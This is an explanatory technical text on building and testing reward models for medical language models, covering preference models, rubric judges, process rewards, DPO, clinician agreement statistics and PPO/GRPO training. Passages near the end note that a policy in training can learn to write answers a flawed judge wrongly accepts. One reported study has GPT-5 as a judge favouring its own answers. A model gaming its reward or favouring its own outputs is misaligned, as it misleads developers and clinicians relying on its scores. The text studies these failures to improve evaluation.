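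A Bradley–Terry model reads an answer and outputs a number with no explanation. Li and colleagues, who built QuarkMed, also used a reward model that writes out its reasoning before it gives a score. Given Answer A, such a model might write that the father takes warfarin, that the answer treats his fall as an ordinary bump, and that the delay could be dangerous, before giving a low score.

To build its "honesty reward", which covers medical accuracy, the team trained the reasoning model on examples whose reasoning and scores people had corrected. The model then scored several answers to each new question, and the team paired higher-scoring answers with lower-scoring ones. After filtering these preference pairs, the team added pairs that people had labelled and fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the combined set. The cases the team sent back to annotators then helped improve both models.

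Li and colleagues don't explain why they needed the Bradley–Terry model when they already had a reasoning model, but they probably wanted faster scoring. The main training run used about 80,000 questions with eight answers each, which could mean 640,000 scores in one pass, and writing a paragraph of reasoning for each would be slow. The drawback is that the Bradley–Terry model learns only which answer won, without the reasoning behind the judgement. If the reasoning model regularly overlooks a drug interaction, the Bradley–Terry model learns to overlook it too, and produces no text in which anyone could spot the omission.

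QuarkMed uses several rewards besides the helpfulness reward, which is based on annotators' preferences. The consistency reward measures whether the final answer follows from the model's own reasoning. Large models supplied the first labels for it, and the team refined them. For style and format, an AI judge applies written rules. Exam questions, diagnoses and prescriptions have known answers, so the team first used fixed rules to score them. They then added a model to recognise synonyms and partly correct answers, which improved disease diagnosis by 3 percentage points over rules alone.

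It is hard to tell how much of this came from clinicians. Medical experts reviewed the example answers that QuarkMed learned from before reinforcement learning, and the reasoning model's training set drew on those examples, so some of the experts' judgement probably reached the honesty reward. But Li and colleagues do not state the annotators' profession or what proportion of the pairs people labelled, and the reasoning model may have labelled most of them.

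### Scoring one sentence at a time

A single score is less useful for long documents. If a clinic note has nineteen correct sentences and one invented referral, a low score for the whole note doesn't show which sentence to fix. A process reward model scores each step separately. The method came from mathematics, where each line of a solution is either valid or not.

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), the team behind LLaMA-Clinic, applied process supervision to medical notes in *Process-Supervised Reward Models for Verifying Clinical Note Generation*. They trained a process reward model based on LLaMA-3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. It covers only the part of the note that gives the diagnosis and the plan. Each medical problem's heading is one step, as is each sentence beneath it. Further steps after each problem and at the end of the note record whether anything is missing, and a last step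 covers overall quality.

Labelling every sentence by hand would have been too expensive, so the team created notes with known errors. They started with notes that Google's Gemini Pro 1.0 had written from mostly artificial conversations between doctors and patients, and treated these notes as correct. Gemini Pro 1.5 then wrote sentences with wrong details, invented information or vague statements. The team swapped these into the notes at random and created a fourth kind of error by deleting sentences. They marked each faulty step with a minus and each correct one with a plus. This produced 9,680 faulty notes from 1,272 conversations, averaging nearly five errors per note.

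After training, the model gives the probability that each step deserves a plus. In one example, a patient has a strained neck after a car accident. A sentence that adds a heat wrap and neck brace nobody had mentioned gets 0.007. The completeness step gets 0.11 because the plan leaves out an MRI scan.

The score for the whole note is the product of the step scores:

$$R(\text{note}) = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_n$$

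Multiplying the scores of ten steps at 0.95 each gives 0.60. If one of those scores drops to 0.01, the product falls to about 0.006, so a single serious error gives the whole note a very low score. Multiplication also penalises length, because twenty steps at 0.95 give only 0.36. The completeness steps are meant to stop the model from favouring short notes that leave things out.

*RGPO* (Hsu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) multiplies scores for the same reason. A language model scores each piece of medical reasoning for coverage, accuracy and redundancy, and the system multiplies together coverage, accuracy and one minus redundancy. Reasoning with full coverage, no redundancy and an accuracy of 0.2 gets 0.2, whereas averaging the three factors would give it 0.73.

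Wang and colleagues tested their model on 80 conversations. For 79 of them, it picked the correct note over versions with planted errors. It picked the note that physicians preferred from three real drafts for 45 conversations, compared with 40 for Gemini Pro 1.5 and about 27 expected from guessing. The 45 is probably too high, because the team used the same 80 cases to choose the best version of the model. They also chose to multiply the step scores rather than average them because multiplying got one more case right.

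The gap between 79 and 45 arose because the model learned to find the kinds of mistake that Gemini had planted, while doctors often prefer a note for other reasons. The scores still had some practical value. In a blinded comparison on 40 other conversations, physicians preferred the notes chosen by a version of the model that did well on both tests to those chosen by a version that did badly on both.

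Physicians decided what counts as a step and what counts as an error, and they inspected the errors that Gemini wrote, but they didn't label the individual steps. Each step was automatically marked plus or minus based on where the errors had been planted. So if an original note already contained a mistake, the model learned to mark it as correct.

### Separate scores for separate qualities

A developer can also score the whole answer several times, once each for accuracy, safety, communication and so on, instead of dividing it into sentences. Separate scores can reveal weaknesses that a single blended score might hide. In *An evidence-guided reinforcement learning method to improve psychiatric reasoning* (2026), the reward model agreed with clinicians about which answer was clearer and more concise in all 152 pairs where both had a preference, but agreed about accuracy and completeness in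 only 147 of 205.

*Multidimensional Rubric-oriented Reward Model Learning via Geometric Projection Reference Constraints* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind called MR-RML. A language model wrote questions for each combination of quality, clinical situation and medical discipline, then wrote criteria for them. The team gathered poor, middling and good answers to each question, and a strong AI judge scored them from 1 to 5. For each quality, the team kept the best answer, the worst and one in between.

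The reward model reads a question, an answer and a description of one quality. Like any language model, it turns text into a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow in a space with many dimensions. The question and the description together set a direction, and an answer ranks higher the further its arrow reaches in that direction.

Training uses two losses of the Bradley–Terry type. One pushes the better answer further along the direction than the middling one, and the middling one further than the worse. The other makes the worse answer stray furthest to the side. If $a$ is the distance along the direction, $d$ is the distance to the side, and the subscripts stand for better, middling and worse, the two losses are

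$$L_{\text{along}} = -\ln\sigma(a_b-a_m)-\ln\sigma(a_m-a_w)$$

$$L_{\text{side}} = -\ln\sigma(d_w-d_m)-\ln\sigma(d_m-d_b)$$

The total loss is a weighted average of the two losses. If the answers reach 3, 2 and 1 units along the direction, the first loss is 0.63. If the worse answer reaches 4 instead of 1, the first loss rises to 2.44.

Jin and colleagues describe this as turning clinical thinking into a mathematical constraint, which is an overstatement, because the same loss would work equally well for ranking non-medical text. The medical content lies in the ordering of the answers, which an AI judge supplied. Experts worked with language models to define and check the standards, and the team reports that this cut expert labour by more than 90%. They also claim that their geometry works much better than ordinary reward modelling, but they give no figures for that comparison. The finished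 policy scored 62.7 on HealthBench, but readers cannot tell from the paper how much the geometry contributed to that score.

MR-RML simply adds the scores for the different qualities together. Geng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ProMedical*, treat safety differently. Their reward is

$$r = \text{clip}(S_1 + \alpha S_2,\; 0,\; 1+\beta) - \lambda S_3$$

Here $S_1$ is the weighted share of essential criteria that the answer meets, $S_2$ counts extras such as empathy, and $S_3$ counts safety violations. The clip keeps the first part between 0 and $1+\beta$. Since $\lambda$ is at least as large as $1+\beta$, one violation cancels out all the points an answer could get. Answer E would get 13/18, or 0.72, for its essential points and then lose more than 1 for suggesting that he could stay at home. It would score below an answer with no useful or dangerous content. This is meant to stop useful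 points from offsetting harmful advice, as they can when a rubric simply adds everything up.

The reward model behind these scores applies Bradley–Terry to one criterion at a time. It takes the criterion as input along with the question and learns which of two answers does better on that criterion alone, so a pair with seven criteria becomes seven training examples. Few of these examples concern safety. In the test set, which the team built in much the same way, only 230 of 5,505 comparisons did.

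Most of ProMedical's training signal came from other models. Gemini 3 Pro drafted the criteria, and GPT-4.1 checked which answers met them. Medical professionals corrected the drafts in batches of 500, and they influenced the drafts they didn't correct through the corrected examples, which went into the prompt for the next batch. The dataset's name suggests that it has 50,000 examples, so even ten batches would cover only a tenth of it.

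### The reward inside DPO

Although direct preference optimization (DPO) builds no separate scorer, it still has a reward, because the policy's own probabilities contain one.

The derivation starts with ordinary reinforcement learning. Developers want the policy $\pi$ to earn a high reward without drifting too far from the model it started from, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. They therefore subtract a KL penalty, a cost that grows with the drift, and look for the policy that maximises

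$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The number β sets how expensive drift is. This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The best policy, $\pi^*$, gives each answer the starting model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward. Dividing by $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities for each question add up to 1. To check the solution, we can rewrite the objective in terms of $\pi^*$, which gives $\beta \ln Z(x) - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$ for each question. The KL divergence can't be negative and is zero only when the policy equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ maximizes the objective.

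Nobody can calculate $Z(x)$, since that would mean adding up a term for every possible answer. But taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta \ln Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same question. Both rewards contain the same $Z(x)$ term, so it cancels, leaving

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\ln\sigma\!\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

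This is the Bradley–Terry loss again, with β times a log ratio in place of each reward. An answer has a high implicit reward if training made it more likely than it was at the start. A developer with both the starting and trained models can calculate this number for any answer, but like an ordinary Bradley–Terry score, it doesn't explain why the answer scored high or low.

In the taxi example, the best-fitting lead for C was ln 2. If β is 0.1, the policy has to multiply C's odds against D by $2^{10}$, or 1,024, to produce that lead. If C is 200 words long, making each word about 3.5% more likely is enough. With a hard label, training has no such stopping point and keeps pushing C and D apart, even though one doctor in three disagreed. The loss also depends only on the gap between the two answers, so it can fall while both become less likely, as long as D's probability drops further.

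The judgements used in DPO can come from different sources. According to Ren and colleagues, the developers of MedFound used DPO with experts' preferences, while the developers of MedS³, another medical model, used it to refine reasoning that the system had found by automated search.

Li and colleagues tried DPO for QuarkMed, pairing the answers to each question that their reward models scored highest and lowest. The resulting model averaged 3.49 out of 5, compared with 3.84 for training with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which reinforces answers that score above the average for their question. DPO scored higher only on comprehensiveness. The result is useful to anyone who already has a reward model, but it isn't evidence about DPO trained on doctors' own choices.

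### Choosing between the designs

| Design | Data needed | Cost of scoring an answer | What people can inspect | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry model | Thousands of preference pairs | Low: the model reads the answer once | A single number | Rewarding a habit that winning answers happen to share |
| Rubric with an AI judge | Criteria for every question | High: a large model marks up to 20 criteria | Every criterion, weight and mark | Missing anything the rubric leaves out |
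| Reasoning reward model | Scored examples with written reasons | High: the model writes its reasons each time | The written reasons, which may not be what decided the score | Giving a convincing reason for a wrong score |
| Process reward model | A label for every step | Low: one reading covers all the steps | A score for each sentence | Missing kinds of error that were not in its training data |
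| Separate scores for each quality | Rankings or marks for each quality | Moderate: one reading for each quality | A profile of strengths and weaknesses | Letting a good total cover for one bad score |
| DPO | Preference pairs | None during training, as there is no separate scorer | Log ratios, if both models are available | Making the preferred answer less likely as well |

The designs also differ in how easily developers can correct them. Suppose a new guideline lets some patients on blood thinners stay at home after a minor bump on the head. With a rubric, a physician can change two or three criteria in an afternoon. Li and colleagues cite this flexibility as an advantage of their AI judge, which assesses style and format using written rules.

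When advice about blood thinners changes, the developer of a Bradley–Terry model has to collect new pairs in which clinicians prefer the updated advice, because the model has no written rule to edit. The developer also has to remove or outnumber the old pairs in which clinicians preferred the opposite. With DPO, the old advice is in the policy itself, so the developer has to retrain the policy.

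## Testing whether the reward agrees with clinicians

Developers test a reward model by having it score answers that were not in its training data, asking clinicians to judge the same answers, and counting how often the scores match the clinicians' judgments. Clinicians also disagree with each other, so even a perfect reward model would disagree with some of them. Before calling a reward model inaccurate, a developer needs to know how often one clinician agrees with another.

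### How often doctors agree

In *ClinAlign*, all three physicians preferred the same answer in 55.2% of cases and split two to one in the rest. Two of the three picked at random would agree in every unanimous case and a third of the split cases, which is about 70% of cases overall.

A single physician matches the majority about 85% of the time, but that figure is inflated because the physician's own vote helped decide the majority. A fairer comparison for a reward is a fourth doctor who had no vote. We can't calculate from the published shares exactly how often a fourth doctor would match the majority, but we can put limits on it if all the doctors come from the same pool and vote independently.

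At one extreme, about 40% of the cases are obvious and the other 60% are toss-ups. A fourth doctor would then match the majority 70% of the time, and so would a reward that perfectly reflected the profession's views, because the majority label on a toss-up is random. At the other extreme, every case is equally hard, and each doctor has an 82% chance of choosing the more popular answer. The fourth doctor would then match 76% of the majority labels, and the perfect reward would match 91%.

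So a reward that matches 75% of such labels agrees with them about as often as another doctor would. If it matches 95%, its developer should suspect that the test labels leaked into training.

ClinAlign's physicians agreed less often with the ordinary users who had first compared the answers than with each other, matching the users' choices in 60% to 64% of cases. A doctor's label therefore predicts another doctor's choice better than a lay user's label does, but only by 6 to 10 percentage points. Part of that gap could come from differences in how the two groups labelled answers, for example if users could call a tie and physicians couldn't.

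### What kappa measures

Raw agreement is hard to interpret because people who guess also agree some of the time. Kappa corrects for this. Suppose two doctors compare the same 100 pairs of answers:

| | Second doctor picks A | Second doctor picks B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doctor picks A | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| First doctor picks B | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

They agree on 70 pairs. If each had picked A half the time at random, they would have agreed on about 50. With $P_o$ for the observed agreement and $P_e$ for the agreement expected by chance, kappa is

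$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e} = \frac{0.70 - 0.50}{1 - 0.50} = 0.40$$

The doctors got 40% of the way from guessing to perfect agreement.

*ClinAlign* reports a kappa of 0.47 for its three physicians, which doesn't fit its vote counts. With two options, chance agreement is at least 50% in the usual version of kappa for several raters, so 70% raw agreement allows a kappa of at most 0.40. A third option would lower chance agreement, and kappa would be 0.47 if physicians had called a tie about 7% of the time. But the paper mentions neither a tie option nor the few three-way splits that one should have produced. The difference matters little in practice, because a single doctor's choice is a noisy label at either value.

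### Four physicians check an AI judge

*CLR-voyance* (Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI judge with clinicians directly. Its model, CLR-voyance-8B, answers questions about hospital patients, such as whether someone is ready to leave intensive care. The team split each patient's record at some point during the stay and gave the model only the earlier part. Another language model was given both parts and used them to write the question, a reference answer and a rubric. The AI judge, Qwen3-32B, which ClinAlign also used as its judge, then marked the model's answer against the rubric.

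A senior and a junior orthopaedic surgeon reviewed the spine cases, and a senior and a junior family doctor reviewed the cases involving obesity. They first edited the rubric without seeing the model's answer, then marked the answer against the criteria they had kept. In total they annotated 230 cases from 101 patients, with about 2,500 criteria.

The doctors judged 89% of the machine-written criteria suitable. The surgeons kept 83% and reworded or added some, while the family doctors kept 94% and never reworded or added any. With only two doctors in each group, we can't tell whether these differences reflect specialty or individual habits. One surgeon wrote all 30 of the additions and 33 of the 38 rewordings. A doctor may also have left a rubric unedited without approving of it. One of the family doctors left only one comment across 676 criteria.

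The doctors were much less happy with the criteria that deduct points, keeping only 27 of 71 (38%). Rubrics use deductions to penalise dangerous advice, so a developer would want to know whether the doctors found the rejected criteria irrelevant, badly worded or wrong.

Some criteria also relied on hindsight. A few cited an event from after the cut, so a sensible answer based on the earlier record could lose points. For the warfarin question, such a criterion would require the answer to mention a bleed that the scan found that evening.

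The judge and the clinicians agreed 76.7% of the time on whether answers met the criteria, for a kappa of 0.42. The kappa between clinicians was 0.70. On the scale by the statisticians Landis and Koch, 0.42 is barely "moderate" agreement and "substantial" starts at 0.61, although Nagar and colleagues cite that scale when they call 0.42 "substantial".

Even these figures may overstate agreement. The 0.70 covers only criteria that the doctors kept, so their disagreements about what belonged in the rubric don't lower it. The doctors and the judge also saw the same machine-written reference answer, which probably made their marks more similar.

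The judge agreed with the doctors most on accuracy, with a kappa of 0.53, and least on communication, with 0.24. Accuracy matters more for safety, but 0.53 is still well below the doctors' agreement with each other. A bigger model would not have helped, since GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and MedGemma-27B, a medical model from Google, all scored between 0.41 and 0.42 when the team pooled the two groups. Showing the two open models five worked examples made almost no difference.

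### Too generous or too strict

A kappa of 0.42 doesn't show whether the judge is too lenient or too strict. The tables in *CLR-voyance* don't list the two kinds of error separately, but a reader can estimate them from the accuracy, the kappa and the share of criteria that clinicians marked as met, which was about 72%. By that estimate, the judge gave credit for roughly four in ten of the criteria that clinicians said the answer had failed, and denied it for about one in six of those they said it had met.

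Language models used as judges seem to lean towards accepting wrong answers elsewhere too, though not all do. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in automatic rewards, cites a language model that accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers to a set of maths problems and rejected 16.2% of the right ones. Another model in the survey accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones.

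The policy learns from the total score, and errors on single criteria can cancel out when a judge adds up the scores. In Nagar and colleagues' results, they cancelled only partly. On a scale from 0 to 1, the judge's score for an answer differed from the clinicians' score by 0.16 on average, and the correlation between the two was 0.48. By comparison, CLR-voyance-8B's headline lead over GPT-5 on the team's own test is 0.07.

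The judge's random errors would mostly average out over the test's 7,927 admissions and leave a lead of that size intact, but a consistent bias towards one model's style would not. The study can't rule out such a bias, because the clinicians marked only CLR-voyance-8B's answers and nobody checked whether the judge scored GPT-5's as leniently.

### Asking which answer is better

The same four doctors also compared whole answers without knowing which model had written them. The table shows how often they preferred CLR-voyance-8B.

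| Opponent | Surgeons, spine cases | Family doctors, obesity cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.6% | 48.0% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-7B, an open medical model | 94.2% | 82.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, the model it started from | 89.5% | 62.7% |

The surgeons liked CLR-voyance-8B far more than GPT-5, while the family doctors had no clear preference. Nagar and colleagues contradict themselves about which judgements the percentages behind these results include. In one passage, they cover every comparison with a winner, and in another, only those where both doctors agreed. The numbers fit the first description. When both family doctors agreed, they chose CLR-voyance-8B over GPT-5 in only 10 of 27 cases.

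Doctors whose agreement on individual criteria was 0.70 hardly agreed, by kappa, on which answer was better. Kappa was about as low for the surgeons (0.03) as for the family doctors (0.05), even though the surgeons made the same choice 78% of the time and the family doctors only 47%.

Kappa can be near zero for two very different reasons. The family doctors really did disagree, at about the rate that two people tossing coins would. The surgeons' low kappa comes from how lopsided their choices were. The following numbers are invented to resemble theirs:

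| | Second surgeon picks the new model | Second surgeon picks the other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First surgeon picks the new model | 76 | 11 | 87 |
| First surgeon picks the other | 11 | 2 | 13 |
| Total | 87 | 13 | 100 |

They agree on 78 cases out of 100, but two people who each picked the new model 87% of the time without reading anything would agree on about 77, mostly because both would pick the new model. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is therefore only 0.03.

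Other statistics, such as Gwet's AC1, estimate chance agreement differently when choices are lopsided. AC1 uses $2\pi(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the average share of choices that went to one option. For the surgeons' table, this gives a chance agreement of 23% instead of 77%, and a score of 0.72. For the earlier table, where the doctors chose A and B equally often, AC1 and kappa are both 0.40.

AC1 better summarises how often the two surgeons agreed. Neither number shows whether they could recognise a bad answer from the new model, because they rarely both rejected its answer. To test this, a developer would have to add cases in which the new model's answer is clearly worse.

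There is also some doubt about how carefully the surgeons read the answers. Their median decision times were 13 and 18 seconds, while the family doctors took 35 to 55 seconds. On the team's test, CLR-voyance-8B's answers averaged about 8,300 characters and GPT-5's about 3,000, so reading one of each would take roughly seven minutes at an ordinary speed. The surgeons might have read some of the text during earlier comparisons of the same case, but 13 seconds is enough to see which answer is longer and little else. In the 79 cases where the two surgeons agreed, the longer answer won 78 times. One of them favoured exhaustive answers on principle, which could partly explain this.

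### A ten-point rating form

If clinicians agree more about single criteria than about whole answers, a form with separate questions might help. *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* (Cornelisse, Kousa and colleagues, 2026) describes one built from 69 publications and three rounds of comments by 23 experts. Raters score ten qualities, including accuracy, safety, recognising uncertainty and avoiding coercion, each on a four-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement.

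Fifteen clinicians tried an earlier version on 250 items, including chatbot replies to health questions from Reddit, medical images and videos, answers to pharmacy questions, and letters from oncologists to family doctors. Depending on the task, two raters gave the same rating on the four-point scale 31% to 53% of the time. When the researchers merged the scale into "agree" and "disagree", agreement rose to between 59% and 80%. The improvement is smaller than it looks because two people rating at random would agree 25% of the time on a four-point scale and 50% on a two-point scale.

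Cornelisse and colleagues also report Gwet's AC2, a version of AC1 that counts close ratings as partial agreement. They chose it because most ratings were likely to fall at one end of the scale. Values ranged from 0.49 to 0.80. They aren't comparable with the kappas above, because under the weights used, a 3 from one rater and a 4 from another count as eight-ninths of an agreement.

A form like this helps identify a model's weaknesses. The raters wrote 4,010 comments, and weaknesses in references and in admitting uncertainty came up across the tasks. The ratings are harder to use for fitting or testing a reward, because doctors often use rating scales differently. Doctors marked more consistently with the yes-or-no criteria in *CLR-voyance*, although they had a reference answer to guide them.

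### When an AI picks the winner

Nagar and colleagues also asked five language models to choose between the answers. They scored the models only on cases where both clinicians had agreed, which left out the hardest cases. The models' agreement with the family doctors ranged from a kappa of 0.40 for GPT-5 to 0.64 for Qwen3-32B, but no model had a kappa above 0.05 with the surgeons.

Kappa is a misleading way to compare how well AI judges predict family doctors' and surgeons' choices, because the surgeons' agreed choices went to CLR-voyance-8B in 78 of 79 cases. A program that always picked that model would be 98.7% accurate but have a kappa of zero. Raw accuracy is more informative for the surgeons, and it was poor, ranging from 43% for GPT-5 to 78% for MedGemma-27B.

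Always picking the longer answer would have matched about 78% of the choices the family doctors agreed on. Qwen3-32B matched 86%, so it contributed something beyond length. GPT-5 matched only 69%, less than the length rule.

GPT-5 was also judging its own answers in some of these cases. It picked its own answer in every spine case where the surgeons agreed that CLR-voyance-8B gave the better one. Nagar and colleagues interpret this as self-preference, the tendency of language models to favour their own text, which other researchers have documented.

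Self-preference may well have played a part, but the other judges' choices make it hard to tell. GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B also picked GPT-5's answer in 91% of those cases. Qwen3-32B comes from the same family as the model that CLR-voyance-8B was built on, so if judges favoured models from their own family, it should have leaned towards CLR-voyance-8B's answers. GPT-5 picked its own answer in about two more cases than the other judges did. Most of the gap between the judges and the surgeons seems to come from a preference that several AI judges share, perhaps for shorter or tidier answers.

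GPT-5 also didn't always choose its own answers. In the obesity cases, it agreed with the family doctors on 72% of the comparisons between its answers and CLR-voyance-8B's. If it had always chosen its own, it would have agreed with them on about 63%. It is still safest for developers to keep a model from judging its own answers. To measure the bias, they can have several models judge the same pairs and check whether each model favours its own answers more than the other models favour them.

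### Agreement with another AI

Developers sometimes test a small judge against a larger one instead of against clinicians. *ClinAlign* did this to choose the judge for its training runs. It collected 11,446 marks on individual criteria from 1,000 HealthBench questions and counted how often each Qwen3 model gave the same mark as GPT-4.1, HealthBench's usual grader.

| Judge | Agreement with GPT-4.1 |
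|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 76.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 80.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 87.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 87.9% |

The team chose Qwen3-32B as the judge because the model seven times its size scored only 0.3 points higher. That is a sensible way to save computing power, but the test measures how closely a judge's judgments match GPT-4.1's. If both models miss a dangerous omission, the test still counts the judge as correct.

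In *CLR-voyance*, where both models also marked answers, GPT-4.1 agreed with the clinicians 76.9% of the time and Qwen3-32B 76.7%. The questions were different, and harder than most HealthBench conversations, so these figures may not apply to HealthBench. If GPT-4.1's figure did apply, Qwen3-32B's 87.6% agreement with GPT-4.1 would be compatible with anything from 65% to 89% agreement with clinicians. That agreement would be lowest if Qwen3-32B differed from GPT-4.1 only where GPT-4.1 agreed with clinicians, and highest if it differed only where GPT-4.1 disagreed with them.

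HealthBench allows a more direct check, because anyone can run a judge on the answers in its published file of physicians' marks and compare the judge's agreement with physicians to the physicians' agreement with each other. But the file covers only the consensus criteria, not the case-specific ones, so a judge that does well on it can be good at recognising when an answer refers someone to emergency care and still miss that the answer doesn't explain the danger of warfarin.

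Combining several AI judges adds less information than their number suggests, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models together carried about as much information as two independent votes.

### A test procedure

The clinicians who test a reward should have had no part in building it, because otherwise the test will miss any mistakes they introduced. Nagar and colleagues used their four doctors' annotations both as examples in the judge's instructions and to test judges, although the main result of 0.42 came from a version without examples. At least three clinicians should judge each case, and the developer should keep their individual votes. The developer can then compare each clinician's votes with the majority of the others, and the reward's judgments with the same majorities.

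The answers need to come from several models, including the one in training. An audit based on old answers quickly goes out of date. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, a judge working without reference answers detected 68% of the wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one. A policy in training can also learn to produce the answers that a judge wrongly accepts, so developers should repeat the test as training goes on.

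Real answers may contain few serious mistakes, so it helps to add some deliberately. A developer could take Answer B, which says the father should go to hospital, and change "today" to "this week", or add a final line saying that rest at home is fine. A padded version of Answer A would show whether the reward scores an answer higher just for being longer. Every test should also compare the reward with a few crude rules, such as picking the longer answer, because a reward that is no more accurate than those rules isn't worth training on.

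Results should be reported separately for each specialty, with at least three or four clinicians in each so that one unusual doctor doesn't represent a whole field. In *CLR-voyance*, GPT-5's kappa as a rubric judge was 0.36 against the surgeons and 0.47 against the family doctors, a difference that the pooled kappa of 0.42 doesn't show. The surgeons also marked 20 points lower than the family doctors on accuracy and 24 points higher on communication, although the two groups saw different patients.

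Agreement should also be reported separately by difficulty, because an average would hide differences between easy and hard problems. One judge in Gupta and Joshi's survey rejected 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter of problems and 49% of those to the hardest quarter.

Finally, the developer should count wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers separately. Suppose clinicians decide that 80 of 100 answers meet a criterion, "sends him to hospital today", and two judges mark the same answers:

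| | Lenient judge | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly rejected, out of 80 that meet it | 4 | 18 |
| Wrongly accepted, out of 20 that don't | 16 | 2 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Kappa | 0.19 | 0.52 |

Both judges are 80% accurate, but the lenient one gives credit to 16 of the 20 answers that would leave the father at home. Gupta and Joshi use a simple measure that separates the two. They subtract both error rates from 1:

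$$J = 1 - \text{rate of wrong acceptance} - \text{rate of wrong rejection}$$

For the lenient judge, $J$ is 1 − 0.80 − 0.05, or 0.15. For the strict judge it is 1 − 0.10 − 0.225, or about 0.68. $J$ is also the average mark for answers that meet the criterion minus the average mark for those that don't. When $J$ is zero, the judge gives both groups the same average mark.

For criteria that deduct points, the dangerous error is a wrong "no", which lets a harmful answer keep its points. A developer should therefore sort errors by whether they gave an answer too many points or too few, and look at the safety criteria separately.

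The number of bad answers in the test matters more than the total number of answers. To measure a wrong-acceptance rate of about 20% to within 5 points, a developer needs roughly 250 answers that clinicians consider failures. If clinicians mark 28% of criteria as failed, as they did in *CLR-voyance*, the developer needs nearly 900 clinician marks for each specialty, and more if many of them come from the same patient. Rare dangers require larger samples, because a judge that catches all 60 of the planted dangerous answers could still be missing one in twenty.

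## Training the language model against the reward

Once a reward model matches clinicians' preferences about as often as clinicians agree with each other, a developer can train the policy to increase the reward. Maximizing the reward is risky, though, because clinicians have only checked it on the kinds of answers that existing models write. Developers therefore penalize the policy for moving away from the model it started as.

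### Reward minus drift

The usual objective is the one behind DPO, the average reward of the policy's answers minus the KL penalty:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The KL divergence is the average of $\ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the answers the policy writes. An answer that has become eight times as likely as it was at the start contributes ln 8, or about 2.1. With β at 0.1, the penalty lowers the reward by 0.21 each time the policy writes that answer.

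*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the reward as at best a proxy for the real aim, so training against it needs some restraint. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) compares the penalty to pessimism in offline reinforcement learning, where a system learning from a fixed set of past data avoids straying far from that data.

The size of β matters enormously. Suppose the starting model answers the question about the father's fall in the style of Answer A (watch him at home) 70% of the time, Answer E (go to hospital, but staying home is fine) 25% of the time, and Answer B (go to hospital today) 5% of the time. Their rubric rewards were −0.28, 0.28 and 1. The exact solution to the objective multiplies each share by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales:

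| β | Like A | Like E | Like B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| 5 | 67% | 27% | 6% |
| 1 | 53% | 33% | 14% |
| 0.2 | 2% | 12% | 86% |
| 0.02 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

With β at 5, training achieves almost nothing. The bottom row looks ideal, but only because the rewards in this example are correct.

Suppose the AI judge makes two mistakes. It overlooks the warning signs in B, which lowers B's reward to 15/18, or 0.83. It also gives full marks to Answer F, which mentions the emergency department and explains the danger of warfarin but includes advice for the daughter to go only if her father gets worse. The starting model writes F once in 10,000 tries. With β at 0.2, the trained policy writes F about once for every 220 answers like B. With β at 0.02, it writes F about eight times as often as B. When the penalty is weak, a small error in the reward can make an answer common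 even though the starting model almost never wrote it.

### PPO and GRPO

Nobody can compute the exact solution, so developers approximate it by repeatedly having the language model write answers, scoring them with the reward model, and adjusting the language model to favor the better ones. The algorithms differ mainly in how they determine which answers count as better.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which the Zhongjing team used, trains a second network to predict the reward the language model's answer will receive. An answer's advantage is roughly its actual reward minus that prediction. If the network predicts 0.45 and the answer receives 0.8, the advantage is 0.35, and PPO makes the answer's words more likely.

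PPO also clips each update. With a clipping range of 0.2, the policy gains nothing more from raising a word's probability once it has risen by 20% since the policy wrote the answer. This limits how far the policy moves in one update. Many small updates in the same direction can still take it far from where it started, so the KL penalty limits how far it moves over the whole run.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), drops the second network. The policy writes several answers to the same question, and each answer's advantage depends on how it compares with the others:

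$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose four answers to the warfarin question receive rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8. Their mean is 0.45 and their standard deviation is about 0.22, so their advantages are about −1.15, −0.23, −0.23 and 1.61. GRPO makes the last answer more likely and the other three less likely, and it pushes the first down the most.

GRPO gives every word in an answer the same advantage, so if the 0.8 answer contains a wrong dose, training reinforces the dose along with everything else. The advantage also depends only on how an answer's reward compares with the others'. If all four answers would leave the father at home, the least bad of them still gets a positive advantage.

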